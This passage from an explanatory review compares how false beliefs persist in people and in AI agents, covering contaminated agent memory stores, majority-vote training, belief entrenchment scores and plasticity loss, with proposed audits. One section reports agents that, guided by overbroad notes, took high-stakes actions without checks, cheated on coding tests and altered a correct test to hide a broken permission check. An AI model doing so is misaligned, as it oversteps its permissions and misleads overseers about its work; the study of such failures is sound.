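The researchers call a store captured when most of its records end up false. They ran five open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 44 invented companies each. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended in capture, 39 ended with at most 31 percent of records false, and only 8 fell in between. The average false share was 79 percent, but just 18 runs ended within 10 percentage points of it. Most stores were almost entirely false and others had nearly recovered, so someone who saw only the average would wrongly picture a moderately contaminated store.

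Luck in the first few steps doesn't explain all of this. Gemma is evidently much easier to mislead about some companies than others. If its average copy function applied equally to every company, it would have written nothing but falsehoods in about a fifth of its runs, but it did so in 28 of 44. It also ended in capture in 10 of 20 runs that began with only one false record in ten, although the table suggests that it copies a lone falsehood just 3 percent of the time. The table's figures come from stores that began mostly false, so the left-hand columns mostly reflect runs that were already recovering. In a related experiment with nine companies, all five models ended with mostly false stores on four of the companies and mostly true stores on the other five.

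It is debatable whether an agent should resist nine false records against one true one, since it can't know the revenue of an invented company and siding with the majority is usually sensible. The mistake comes later, when it double counts the evidence by treating its own copies as further support. After 150 false answers, the store contains 159 false records and 1 true one, but the outside evidence is still only 9 to 1. Siding with the majority can't justify false answers in the runs that began with nine true records.

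### When a single falsehood spreads

A simple rule predicts whether a rare falsehood will spread. If a small share f of the records is false, a draw of eight includes a false one with a probability of about 8 × f, and it almost never includes two. Let c be the chance that the agent copies a lone falsehood. The false share then tends to grow if:

8 × f × c > f, or c > 1/8

Likewise, in a mostly false store, the true share tends to grow only if the agent answers correctly more than one time in eight (12.5 percent) when just one of the records it sees is true. Gemma does so 7 percent of the time on average, and it copies a lone falsehood 3 percent of the time. Both rates are below the threshold, so a Gemma store that is almost all true or almost all false tends to stay that way. This is a large part of why the runs split.

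*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* also tests the rule on real facts, the capitals of 36 places. The rule correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs that began 10 percent false. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured the copy rate in the same runs they were predicting. Also, only about 19 of those runs ended in capture, so always guessing that the share would fall would have been right up to 341 times.

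Knowing the answer beforehand partly protects an agent. When all eight records gave a wrong capital, the models copied it 71 percent of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best. Even when the store began 90 percent false, about 17 percent of the runs on real capitals ended in capture, compared with 76 percent of the same two models' runs on invented companies. An agent's memory is more like the invented companies in this respect, because it mostly holds things the agent could not have learned in training, such as a client's preferences or last week's test results.

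Larger models did no better. When stores about invented companies began 90 percent false, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in capture in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. The researchers had predicted capture in fewer than half of the runs. Newer models had replaced both by the time of the study, so it is uncertain how the best current models would behave.

### Early checks, majority filters and labels

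One remedy is to add some verified records from outside in place of the agent's own answers. One experiment did this at 15 of its 150 steps. Without these checks, 47 percent of runs ended in capture. The rate was 40 percent when the checks came at the end, 33 percent when they were spread evenly, and 20 percent when they came at the start. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a later experiment with 220 runs per schedule and between 45 and 120 checks.

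A true record has more effect in a small store. If a store holds nine false records and one true one, adding 15 true records lowers the false share from 90 to 36 percent, and the agent's next draw will probably include several true records. If the agent first writes another 135 false records, adding the same 15 lowers the share only from 99 to 90 percent. A rule requiring a tenth of an agent's memory to be verified would treat both cases as equally safe.

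Another remedy is to save an answer only if it agrees with the majority of the records the agent has just read. This filter helped or did no harm when the store began mostly true. When the store began mostly false, the filter blocked the agent's corrections and let falsehoods through. For three models, it raised the false share from an average of between 73 and 93 percent to over 99 percent. Training on a majority answer can entrench a mistake in much the same way. The reviewers in Zhu and colleagues' method avoid this particular problem because they compare each lesson with the task's rules and the results of the attempts, so they can reject a mistake even when the majority shares it.

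Labels showing where each record came from lowered contamination in only two of the five models. In one model they cut the copy rate from 80 to 22 percent, but in another they raised it from 31 to 58 percent. Labels had a consistent effect only when they correlated with the truth, and the agent's own answers were only as accurate as the records behind them. Origin labels could in principle prevent double counting, since an answer copied from other records should add no evidence to them, but these agents did not use the labels that way.

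### Ranked records and withdrawn claims

All these results depend on the program drawing records at random. Memory systems more often rank records by their similarity to the question. When the researchers switched to a common ranking method, capture fell from 53 to 3 percent in stores that began mostly true, and rose from 93 to 100 percent in stores that began mostly false. In a preliminary test, the ranking returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, so what the agent wrote did not affect what it read next. Ranking also did not help the agent find the truth, because the question contains neither the true figure nor the false one. Under this method, the early records matter even more, and the one-in-eight rule no longer applies.

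The researchers wrote down most of their predictions in advance and published the failures. They list 37 of the 87 claims they graded as withdrawn, failed, corrected, undecidable or limited in some other way. Many of the problems came from using only three companies at first. The copy function measured on those three predicted that Gemma would end in capture in 8.5 percent of runs, but the true figure across 44 companies was 68 percent. When measured again on all 44, the function predicted 61 percent. The correlation between how often models copied early on and how often they ended in capture also fell with more companies, from at least 0.92 to between 0.31 and 0.80.

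They also withdrew their explanation of why the outcome seems settled so early. Whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the first 15 runs. They had attributed this to the store's growth, which makes each new record count for less. But a store that starts with ten records remains small enough to reach either extreme until about step 49.

### True notes that become unsafe rules

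A note can also mislead without being false. Suppose a user tidying up old files tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent notes that this user does not want to confirm actions, and in a later session changes the details of a large payment without checking. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, call this overgeneralisation, because the note covers more situations than the original conversation justified. They let models write notes during harmless conversations, loaded the notes into new sessions, and compared the results with sessions that had no memory. The table gives some of the largest effects.

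| Earlier conversation | Later behaviour | Model | Without notes, % | With notes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User waives confirmation for a minor chore | Takes a high-stakes action without a necessary check | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Below 1 | 66–81 |
| Upset user asks for kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 55 |
| User complains that feedback missed errors | Finds flaws in a sound argument | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1 | 60 |
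| Agent updates outdated software tests | Cheats on coding tests that contradict the instructions | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 | 74 |

Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the last experiment, was less affected by notes than some other models, cheating 18 percent of the time without them and 19 percent with them.

The first result depends partly on interpretation, because the user's "You don't need to keep asking me" could reasonably be a lasting instruction. But the agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without disturbing anyone, which is hard to justify on any interpretation. Of 599 notes about permission, 93 percent were broader than the instruction that prompted them.

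Much of the harm seems to come from writing the summary. In another experiment, a correct test had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82 percent of cases when it had its own notes, but in only 1 percent when it had the full transcripts of the earlier sessions. However, transcripts raised the rate of unsafe actions by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to between 10 and 60 percent, so agents can overgeneralise when reading past sessions as well as when summarising them.

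The notes went straight into a new session, so these experiments show one large error of generalisation rather than a gradual drift. Drift could follow if the agent kept adding notes. An agent that skips a check and sees no immediate harm might record that the check was unnecessary, and it would have little chance of finding out if this was wrong.

### Stores that replace old records

Many memory systems update, summarise or delete records instead of keeping everything. Claude's running summary of a user, mentioned earlier, is one such system. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe these systems in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* and warn that repeated summarising can gradually distort a fact. They propose checking each change against trusted facts before accepting it, but this is a conceptual design.

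Replacing records changes the mathematics. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of spoiling a correct record and a 4 percent chance of repairing a wrong one. The wrong share eventually settles at:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20

The share of wrong records reaches 20 percent whether the records all started out correct or all started out wrong, so an average is much less misleading here. But if the agent never repairs anything, 63 percent of the initially correct records will be wrong after 100 rewrites, and the original facts may be impossible to recover.

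If a store keeps every record, the agent might still find the true ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* tested four models on stores built to be 90 percent false. On a single attempt, the models answered only 13 to 23 percent of questions correctly. Given eight attempts, each with a new random draw of records, they answered 63 to 75 percent of questions correctly at least once. A low score on such a store therefore doesn't mean the information is gone, although an agent with eight conflicting answers still has to work out which one is right.

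### The planted-record test

An auditor can measure an agent's copy function directly by planting falsehoods in a duplicate of its store. The auditor chooses facts with known answers that the model could not have learned in training. For each fact, the auditor gives the agent seven true records and one false one, then asks about the fact. Building each set of records by hand avoids the selection problem in the table of copy functions, because every fact contributes to every column. The agent should not save its answers during this part of the test.

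Suppose the agent repeats the falsehood for 10 of 200 facts, or 5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 9 percent, which is below the one-in-eight threshold. But the agent might copy every falsehood about one kind of fact and none about the rest. The auditor should therefore test each fact several times, varying the false values and the order of the records, and look at the results for each fact separately. Repeating the test with seven false records and one true one shows whether the agent could recover from a store that is already mostly wrong.

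The auditor should then let the agent read and write normally, with its real search method, in many separate copies of the store, and calculate the false share in each copy using an outside list of correct answers that the agent never sees. These checks should be most frequent at the beginning, when a correction does the most good. The useful results are the proportion of runs that end in capture and the facts on which capture occurs.

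Overgeneralised notes need a different test, because they may contain nothing false. The auditor can give the agent a permission that clearly applies to one harmless task, let it write its own note, and then start a new session with a simulated task where acting on that permission would be dangerous. Reading the note is not enough, because Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict how often the agent later acted unsafely.

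## Reasoning that strengthens the first answer

A belief can also grow stronger without new records or training data when a person or model keeps reasoning from the first answer. Psychologists have mostly studied this in people as a failure to give up an early interpretation when later evidence contradicts it.

### Holding on to a first interpretation

In the usual test of this bias against disconfirming evidence, participants learn about a situation one sentence at a time. In an example from *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, the first sentence is "Jenny can't fall asleep". Participants rate several explanations, including that Jenny is worried about her ill mother and that she is excited about Christmas morning. They then learn that she can't wait for morning, which should lower the first rating and raise the second. The blurred pictures in Zhao and colleagues' study work the same way.

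Patients with less flexible beliefs tend to have more severe delusions. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that belief inflexibility has a medium-sized link with overall severity, a medium to large link with conviction, and small links with distress and preoccupation. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* found that conviction was related to only one of its factors, which combined poor use of evidence with excessive switching between answers.

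The bias may be less selective than its name suggests. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes an analysis that included 43 patients with delusions. The severely deluded patients rated disproved explanations too high, but also confirmed ones too low. Someone who makes poor use of all evidence will be slow to correct a mistake, but should also be slow to become convinced of one.

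It also doesn't seem to affect every belief. Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012), in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, gave patients with schizophrenia advice about matters unrelated to their delusions. The patients revised their judgements and were not overconfident. This fits poorly with the marble experiment described earlier, in which patients gave too little weight to other people's guesses.

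### When early evidence counts for more

The order of the evidence may also matter. Lincoln and colleagues describe a proposal by Ashinoff, Singletary, Baker and Horga that overly strong high-level priors cause a primacy bias, in which early interpretations outweigh later evidence and become harder to change over time.

Two of those researchers had worked on an earlier experiment with 24 patients with schizophrenia and 21 healthy controls. Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019), in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, used a version of the beads task with real money at stake. Participants started each round with $30, paid 30 cents per bead and lost $15 for naming the wrong jar. They also reported their confidence before each draw, which the researchers modelled in log-odds:

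new belief = w × old belief + v × evidence from the new bead

If w is 1, early and late beads count equally. Early beads count less than late ones if w is below 1, and more if it is above 1. Suppose one jar holds 60 percent blue beads and 40 percent green, the other holds the reverse, v is 1, and someone draws two blue beads followed by two green ones. They should end up undecided. With a w of 0.8 they would be 43 percent confident in the mostly blue jar, and with a w of 1.2 they would be 60 percent confident.

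Patients with more severe delusions had a higher w (a correlation of 0.46, which is imprecise in so small a sample). They also drew more beads in the hardest version and gave more accurate answers, which is the opposite of jumping to conclusions. Patients as a group drew fewer beads than controls after adjustment for delusion severity, but lower socioeconomic status seemed to account for that.

*Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* tested 90 members of the public on a task in which the correct answer could change. Participants saw up to ten spots appear one after another and imagined them as footballs kicked by one of two players with poor aim. After each kick, the players had a 10 percent chance of swapping, and participants had to say who kicked last. Later kicks should therefore count for more, and the sample as a whole did give them more weight.

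The researchers compared the 18 people who reported the most psychosis-like experiences with the 18 who reported the fewest. Over about 1,300 rounds each, the first group gave less weight to the ninth and tenth kicks (p = 0.005 and 0.011), but the groups did not differ significantly on the first eight.

People's pupils tended to widen when a kick suggested that the players had swapped or came at a moment of uncertainty. In the psychosis-prone group, pupils responded less overall and followed these signals less reliably. Across all 90 people, those whose pupils followed the signals more closely also relied more on late evidence. The researchers suggest that brief surges of arousal help new evidence displace an old belief, but their data are correlational and the group differences were generally small. One difference, in how much surprise and uncertainty increased the weight people gave to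 a kick, was no longer significant (p = 0.1) when the researchers excluded one participant with a history of drug-induced psychosis.

Both studies found a weaker preference for recent evidence, which is a milder effect than first impressions outweighing all later evidence. This weaker preference may have helped in the beads task, because the jar never changes and every bead should count equally. It is also hard to reconcile with the card games, where paranoid players acted as if they expected constant change. *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* contrasts the two sets of findings and suggests that the difference may depend on whether a belief is perceptual or abstract.

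### Why a sound belief has no expected direction

There is a way to detect reasoning that favours its own starting point without knowing the right answers. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it considers each one, must equal its present belief. This is called the martingale property. For a hypothesis H and possible pieces of evidence e, the proof takes one line:

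sum of P(e) × P(H given e) = sum of P(H and e) = P(H)

Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that a jar is mostly blue, again with proportions of 60 to 40. They should expect a blue bead 56 percent of the time, which would raise their confidence to 85.7 percent. A green bead would lower it to 72.7 percent. The average is:

0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727 = 0.80

Their confidence will rise more often than it falls, but the falls are larger. It is the average change that must be zero.

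He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models. They take a model's first and final beliefs on many questions and fit a straight line:

final belief − first belief = M × first belief + constant

The slope M is the score. If a model's beliefs on two questions start at 0.2 and 0.8, and reasoning moves them to 0.1 and 0.9, the changes are −0.1 and +0.1. The slope is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33, when it should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

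### Scores for six models

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers either gave them no special instructions or told them to question or defend their first view.

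The table averages the published scores over the six models and three kinds of instruction. Each score is for a single step of reasoning.

| Task | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Reddit opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper decisions | 0.057 | 0.143 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 individual scores were positive. The three negative ones all came from paper decisions in which the researchers had told the model to defend its first view. He et al. report 0.086 for the paper decision task, which is the average when minus signs are ignored. Small scores can add up over several steps. If every step had a score of 0.1 and beliefs moved away from 50 percent, a first belief of 60 percent would reach 66 percent after five steps.

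Telling the models to question themselves made little difference overall, but it helped in forecasting, where it lowered the average step-by-step score from 0.031 to 0.018. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, which the averages support for forecasting and Reddit opinions but not for paper decisions.

The measurement of belief is the weakest part of the study. The probabilities came from another model, usually GPT-4o, rather than from the model doing the reasoning. GPT-4o gave a probability before the reasoning began and after each step, with instructions to answer as an independent observer. The scores therefore partly measure how the reasoning affected a reader. If GPT-4o already leaned towards "yes" and a model trained on similar text then argued for "yes", GPT-4o might become more confident even if the reasoning model's own belief had not moved. Two people rated about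 20 problems each, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, which shows broad agreement but does not rule out this explanation.

Random errors in the ratings are less of a worry because they would hide entrenchment rather than create a false appearance of it. If the judge accidentally rates a first belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which lowers the score.

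In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also had larger errors. Step-by-step forecasts with a score near zero did slightly better than answering 50 percent every time, while those with a score of 0.04 did worse. For paper decisions, He and colleagues found no such relationship, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy measure of quality.

### When growing confidence is justified

A positive score doesn't prove that the reasoning is bad. The martingale property applies to a learner's own expectations, so an auditor averaging over real questions should expect a slope of zero only if the learner's first beliefs were well calibrated. A model whose first answers are too cautious should become more confident as it works through a problem.

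In the example with a slope of 0.33, suppose that events the model first rates at 20 percent actually happen 10 percent of the time, and those it rates at 80 percent happen 90 percent of the time. Reasoning that moves these ratings to 10 and 90 percent corrects the model's underconfidence and lowers its average squared error from 0.10 to 0.09. If the first ratings had been accurate, the same changes would have produced the same slope but raised the error from 0.16 to 0.17.

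To tell them apart, the auditor needs some questions with known answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The auditor can then fit a second line:

final belief − outcome = excess × first belief + constant

The excess, the part of the score that calibration does not justify, is 0 for the underconfident model and 0.33 for the accurate one. Unlike the score, whose main advantage is that it needs no answers, this check requires them, and it can't be used on questions of value. But a random sample of questions with known answers would be enough to show whether a model's first beliefs are generally too cautious.

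He et al. found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, as it would if it were correcting underconfidence. But higher scores went with larger forecasting errors, and they should have gone with smaller ones if that were the whole explanation.

### What a score of zero can miss

An agent can also have a perfect score while its beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose it assumes its reports are a fair sample and updates correctly on that assumption, but its source passes on only reports that favour "yes". Its beliefs might move from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.8 to 0.9. Both rise by 0.1, so the slope is zero. The auditor could still notice the shift by checking the line's constant, which should also be zero for a well-calibrated learner.

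Even the constant can't reveal a false belief once that belief stops changing. In the lending example, the bank's false belief stays the same, so the Martingale Score can't detect the error, though a random audit can.

If an agent searches for evidence that supports its first belief, the score will probably be positive, but the fault may lie in the search rather than in how the agent weighs the evidence. To check this, the auditor can give the agent a fixed, balanced set of documents and see whether the slope disappears. He et al. studied only the models' internal reasoning, so their results don't show how the models would respond to outside evidence.

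### Networks that can no longer learn

A different failure, loss of plasticity, can look similar from outside. A model with entrenched beliefs misjudges evidence but may still be able to learn from it. A network that has lost plasticity struggles to learn new things even from good data. It may still remember its old tasks perfectly well, so this isn't the same as forgetting. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparison with a newly initialised network:

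loss of plasticity = error of the old network − error of a new network, after the same training on the same task

Early work described part of this problem as a primacy bias. Reinforcement learning agents often store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. Many got worse when they trained more on each experience, although this should have helped them learn faster. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on the first experiences, and found that periodically resetting parts of the network helped. This only loosely resembles human first impressions, because the network becomes less able to change, whatever the subject.

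Klein and colleagues doubt that repeated training is the main cause of plasticity loss, since agents can lose plasticity without much of it. They think changing data is the most likely cause. An agent's data change whenever its behaviour does, and many agents also learn from targets based on their own changing predictions. As an agent improves, these targets can grow large, producing large errors that increase the network's weights. Large weights are associated with unstable training and with units that no longer respond usefully to their inputs. Researchers still disagree about whether unresponsive units cause the loss of plasticity or are only a symptom of it, and about whether changing inputs or changing targets matter more.

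Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain why ordinary training may not repair the damage. The adjustment to a weight leading into a unit is proportional to:

error signal × sensitivity of the unit × input

A unit stuck at an extreme has a sensitivity of zero, so its incoming weights never change, however large the error. Two units that have become exact copies receive matching adjustments, so they remain copies and the network has fewer distinct features than units. Joudaki and colleagues prove that standard training can't move a network out of either state. They also argue that compressing information into fewer features helps a network generalise on its current task but makes it more likely to end up in these states.

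The researchers deliberately copied units and then tried to separate them. Adding random noise to the training updates, or randomly switching units off, let small networks escape the trap. Vision transformers, a larger type of network for images, also escaped after a small disturbance but did not move far from it. These experiments confirm that the trap exists, but they don't measure how often it causes the problem in ordinary agents.

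### The retraining test

An auditor can test whether an agent can still learn by training a copy of it on new, reliable data and measuring how fast its error falls. For comparison, the auditor trains a second network on the same data with the same settings. If the agent is small, the second network can be newly initialised. If the agent is a language model, the second network has to be something else, such as an earlier saved version of the model, because a new network would have to learn the language first.

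The auditor should use two datasets, one that contradicts the suspected false belief and one on an unrelated subject. Suppose the reference network halves its error in 500 steps on both. If the agent takes 550 steps on the unrelated data and 3,000 on the contradicting data, it can still learn, but the false belief is deeply entrenched. If it takes 3,000 steps on both, it has probably lost plasticity, and better data alone may not be enough to correct the belief.

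Some beliefs that look permanent will pass this test easily, such as a wrong answer that a language model has settled on by training on its own votes. When the model is confidently wrong, training on the correct label produces a large correction. In a simple model with one parameter for the question and a step size of 0.1, the probability of the right answer would rise from 1 to 50 percent in fewer than 60 steps. The usual training data had kept the belief in place, and the network could still unlearn it.

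The auditor should measure error on examples held back from the retraining. Klein and colleagues describe experiments in which networks previously trained on changing data still fitted their training examples well but did worse on new ones. The auditor could also try several learning rates, because large weights can alter the effective size of each update and make a network look less capable of learning than it is.

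## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

A false belief can last because the learner weighs its evidence badly, or because the belief affects what evidence the learner gets. The retraining test distinguishes these two causes in a single agent, and the cases can be grouped the same way.

| | Data independent of the belief | Data shaped by the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence weighted correctly | Errors shrink as evidence accumulates | A false belief can last (trapped beekeepers, the lending model) |
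| Evidence weighted wrongly | The estimate is unstable or overconfident (the thermometer, the Fisher task, the card games) | A false belief can last and grow (majority votes, agents' own notes) |

### Bad weights and bad data

Suppose a commuter's usual road takes 30 minutes. A back road averages 25 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. The commuter expects it to take 28 and considers this guess as reliable as one trip. The first trip, behind a tractor, takes 40 minutes. The commuter correctly gives the guess and the trip equal weight, so the new estimate is 34 minutes. That is slower than the usual road, so the commuter never takes the back road again, and the estimate stays 9 minutes too high.

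A second commuter gives every new trip a weight of 0.8, which is far too much, but has to take the back road every day to drop off a child. The tractor raises this commuter's estimate to 37.6 minutes, and two average trips bring it back to 25.5. The estimate never settles, and in the long run it is typically off by about 4 minutes, but it is too high as often as it is too low, so its average is right.

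The two faults are worse together. If the second commuter could choose freely, their estimate would eventually jump above 30 by chance, and they would abandon the back road for good. Someone who weighs the trips correctly will probably never abandon it, because their estimate settles near 25.

Weighting evidence badly can also keep a belief in place, even when the data don't support it. A learner that gives new evidence almost no weight will barely change its beliefs. One that gives extra weight to evidence it already agrees with in effect selects its data after they arrive.

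Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, compared the two columns directly. They used language models that adjust some of their own weights while processing text. In the closed loop, a model wrote a passage, trained on it, and wrote the next. A comparison model also wrote and read its own passages but discarded the updates. After about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the smallest model in the loop had become much worse at predicting human-written text, giving the actual next token about a twentieth of the probability it would have given without the updates. Two larger models also got worse, one by more and the other by much less.

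The same kind of update improved predictions when the text came from books. Luo and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the original model write all the passages while a second copy trained on them. This removed more than 98 percent of the damage in the two smaller models, even though the second copy still trained on machine-written text. In the smallest model, the second copy's weights moved further from their starting point than the model's weights had in the loop. Most of the damage therefore came from the effect of each update on later training text. The smallest model ended up repeating itself almost constantly, which is a general breakdown rather than a particular false belief.

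### When a small error runs away

Suppose a learner receives both self-selected data and outside evidence in every round. Let s and o be the weights it gives them, and let g be the error in the self-selected data for each unit of error in the belief. If the outside evidence is right on average, then:

new error = old error × (1 + s × (g − 1) − o)

A small error keeps growing if s × (g − 1) is greater than o, meaning that the data it produces increase it by more than outside evidence reduces it. If s is 0.2 and g is 1.5, the self-selected data add 10 percent to the error each round. After 50 rounds, the error has grown more than elevenfold if o is 0.05, but has shrunk to 8 percent of its original size if o is 0.15.

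Whether the error grows or shrinks depends on how much weight the learner gives its own data relative to outside evidence. Doubling both weights only makes the error change faster.

The one-in-eight rule for agents' notes is a version of this condition, because a rare falsehood spreads when new records are false more often than old ones. Majority voting can also meet the condition, because it enlarges small leads.

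The condition applies only to small errors, so it can't show whether a store that is already mostly false will recover. A belief can also become locked in without running away, as happened when the first commuter's estimate stopped changing.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence what they predict, and derived conditions under which repeated retraining settles down. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises the main condition as a ratio that has to be below one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case in which each outcome is the sum of a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and β times the current prediction. Each round of retraining multiplies the error by β, which an auditor can calculate from two successive updates:

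β = second change in the prediction / first change

Suppose a website's prediction of how long people will watch a video goes from 50 seconds to 58 and then 62. The second change divided by the first is 4/8, or 0.5, so the prediction will settle at 66. If it had gone from 58 to 70, the ratio would be 1.5 and the prediction would run away. The calculation can mislead if viewers' tastes change between updates, and it can't be done once the prediction has stopped changing. A prediction that settles can also be inaccurate about the video itself. In this example, the video's quality accounts for only 33 of the 66 seconds, and the website's promotion accounts for the rest.

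Hardt also shows how a little outside data can stabilise a language model trained mostly on its own text. If 10 percent of each round's data is real and the latest model writes the rest, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, leaving 12 percent of the original error after 20 rounds. The error shrinks much more slowly if developers also keep all the old data. If the initial dataset is the same size as each later addition, about half the original error remains after 1,000 rounds. This may help explain why early checks worked best for agents that never delete their notes.

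The spacing of interruptions also matters. Luo and colleagues replaced some of the 105 passages in their loop with passages from books. At regular intervals, 11 replacements left 37 percent of the harm and 33 replacements left 6 percent. When they grouped the 33 replacements into bursts, about 60 percent remained. If s, g and o were fixed, the order of the rounds would make no difference. But in the experiment, each update did more damage the longer the loop had been running, so regular interruptions were more effective.

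### Eight mechanisms compared

In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent playing a game tried to fuse two gems and got worthless slag. Its instructions for a later round ruled out all higher-level fusions, including combinations it had never tried. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) points out that when one agent restates a belief from a team's shared memory, it adds agreement but no evidence. Filters that blocked these restatements also blocked most true claims.

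| Mechanism | Evidence in people | Evidence in machines | Signature | Detector | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast guess trains itself | Proposed but untested | Conjectured | Confidence stays high while accuracy falls | Calibration gap, before and after learning | Subjects without known answers |
| Counting evidence twice | Fisher and marble tasks | Shown in some models, while others underuse repeated evidence | Confidence rises after a repetition | Restatement test | Restatements that add real information |
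| Mistaking noise for change | Card games, with inconsistent results | Simulated | Learning rate rises with noise | Learning-rate test | Beliefs with no measurable noise or change |
| Treating one's own actions as evidence | None yet in patients | Shown in a small network, unclear in large models | Belief moves after a random action | Randomised-action test | Whether the error survives feedback |
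| Avoiding contrary evidence | Shown in healthy people, unclear in patients | Simulated in lending, shown in single cases of agents | Success on chosen cases hides errors on others | Random audit | Rare cases and dangerous actions |
| Training on majority answers | No direct counterpart | Shown | Agreement outruns accuracy | Questions with known answers | Errors outside the labelled set |
| Rereading one's own notes | No direct counterpart | Shown with invented facts | Stores end mostly true or mostly false | Planted-record test | True notes that are too broad |
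| Reasoning from the first answer | Belief-updating tasks, with mixed results | Shown in older models, with another model judging their beliefs | Beliefs move further the way they already lean | Martingale Score | False beliefs that no longer change |

The machine evidence is strongest for training on majority answers and for rereading notes, but nobody has run comparable experiments on people for either. For double counting, experiments on patients have given more consistent results than those on language models. The table therefore gives little support for a single fault common to people and machines.

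Most of the detectors need an answer from outside the loop. This is hard to avoid because a decisive majority can look highly reliable even when it is wrong, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* explains.

### Bodies, company and copies

A person's beliefs depend partly on signals from the body. People with Capgras delusion often lack the usual bodily arousal when they see a familiar face, which might make a relative seem like a stranger. But some people with frontal lobe damage also lack this arousal and have no delusion, so its absence is not enough by itself to cause one.

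Drugs can cause psychosis directly. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes experiments from around 1970 in which high doses of amphetamine made volunteers psychotic within hours or days, and the volunteers recovered within days of stopping. An engineer can edit a model's weights, but this resembles giving a drug much less than the simulated antipsychotic treatment might suggest.

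Fear and isolation can also help sustain a person's delusion. An agent can have a variable that represents mood, or receive no outside data, but neither is good evidence that it feels distress or loneliness. Treatments that work by making someone feel safer may have no equivalent for a machine.

Researchers can copy an agent exactly, change one thing, such as a single belief, and compare the results, which they cannot do with a patient. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent's memory file wrongly stated that the agent could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from an identical copy, the copy built taller towers.

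Researchers can also use complete logs to trace where a false belief came from. But *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the original record may not be enough, because later records may be based on it. Resetting the whole agent is more thorough but loses useful learning. When Luo and colleagues reset their model's adjustable weights after every eight passages, most of the damage disappeared, but the model kept only 44 percent of the benefit it had gained from real text.

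A program can also check many answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives verified answers more weight in a majority vote, so a correct minority answer can win. Such checking works for arithmetic, but not for a belief about what a client wants.

### Why this delusion and not another

The philosopher Matthew Parrott argues in *Delusional Predictions and Explanations* that predictive processing explains only part of how a delusion forms. Suppose someone who usually holidays in Spain goes to Greece because Spain has become too expensive. The price explains why they didn't go to Spain, but not why they chose Greece over Italy or staying at home. Similarly, a strong prediction error might explain why a man stops believing that the woman in front of him is his mother. It doesn't explain why he decides that she is an impostor rather than that she has changed her appearance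 or that he has a brain injury, or why he doesn't reserve judgement.

Bayesian models can hide this gap by giving a reasonable prior probability to the impostor idea, which most people would never consider. Parrott suggests three ways it might become a candidate. The mind may fail to filter out absurd ideas, it may consider too few ordinary ones, or an extreme prediction error may eliminate all the existing candidates. He concedes that each proposal works only if the person thinks of the idea in the first place, which none of them explains.

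One reply is that a theory of why delusions last doesn't have to explain their content. Parrott himself accepts that a partial explanation is still useful. Harding and colleagues also partly address content, suggesting that people's fast guesses depend on their experience, so someone with a history of trauma may more readily reach a threatening interpretation. That could explain a general tendency towards persecutory delusions, but not a belief about one particular neighbour.

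The objection also applies to machines, because the runaway condition predicts that an error will grow but not which error it will be. Researchers can sometimes tell which error to expect by measuring a model's leading answers before training, or by planting the falsehood themselves. This is much harder when an agent writes its own explanations, because there is no fixed list of candidates.

### A theory that fits everything

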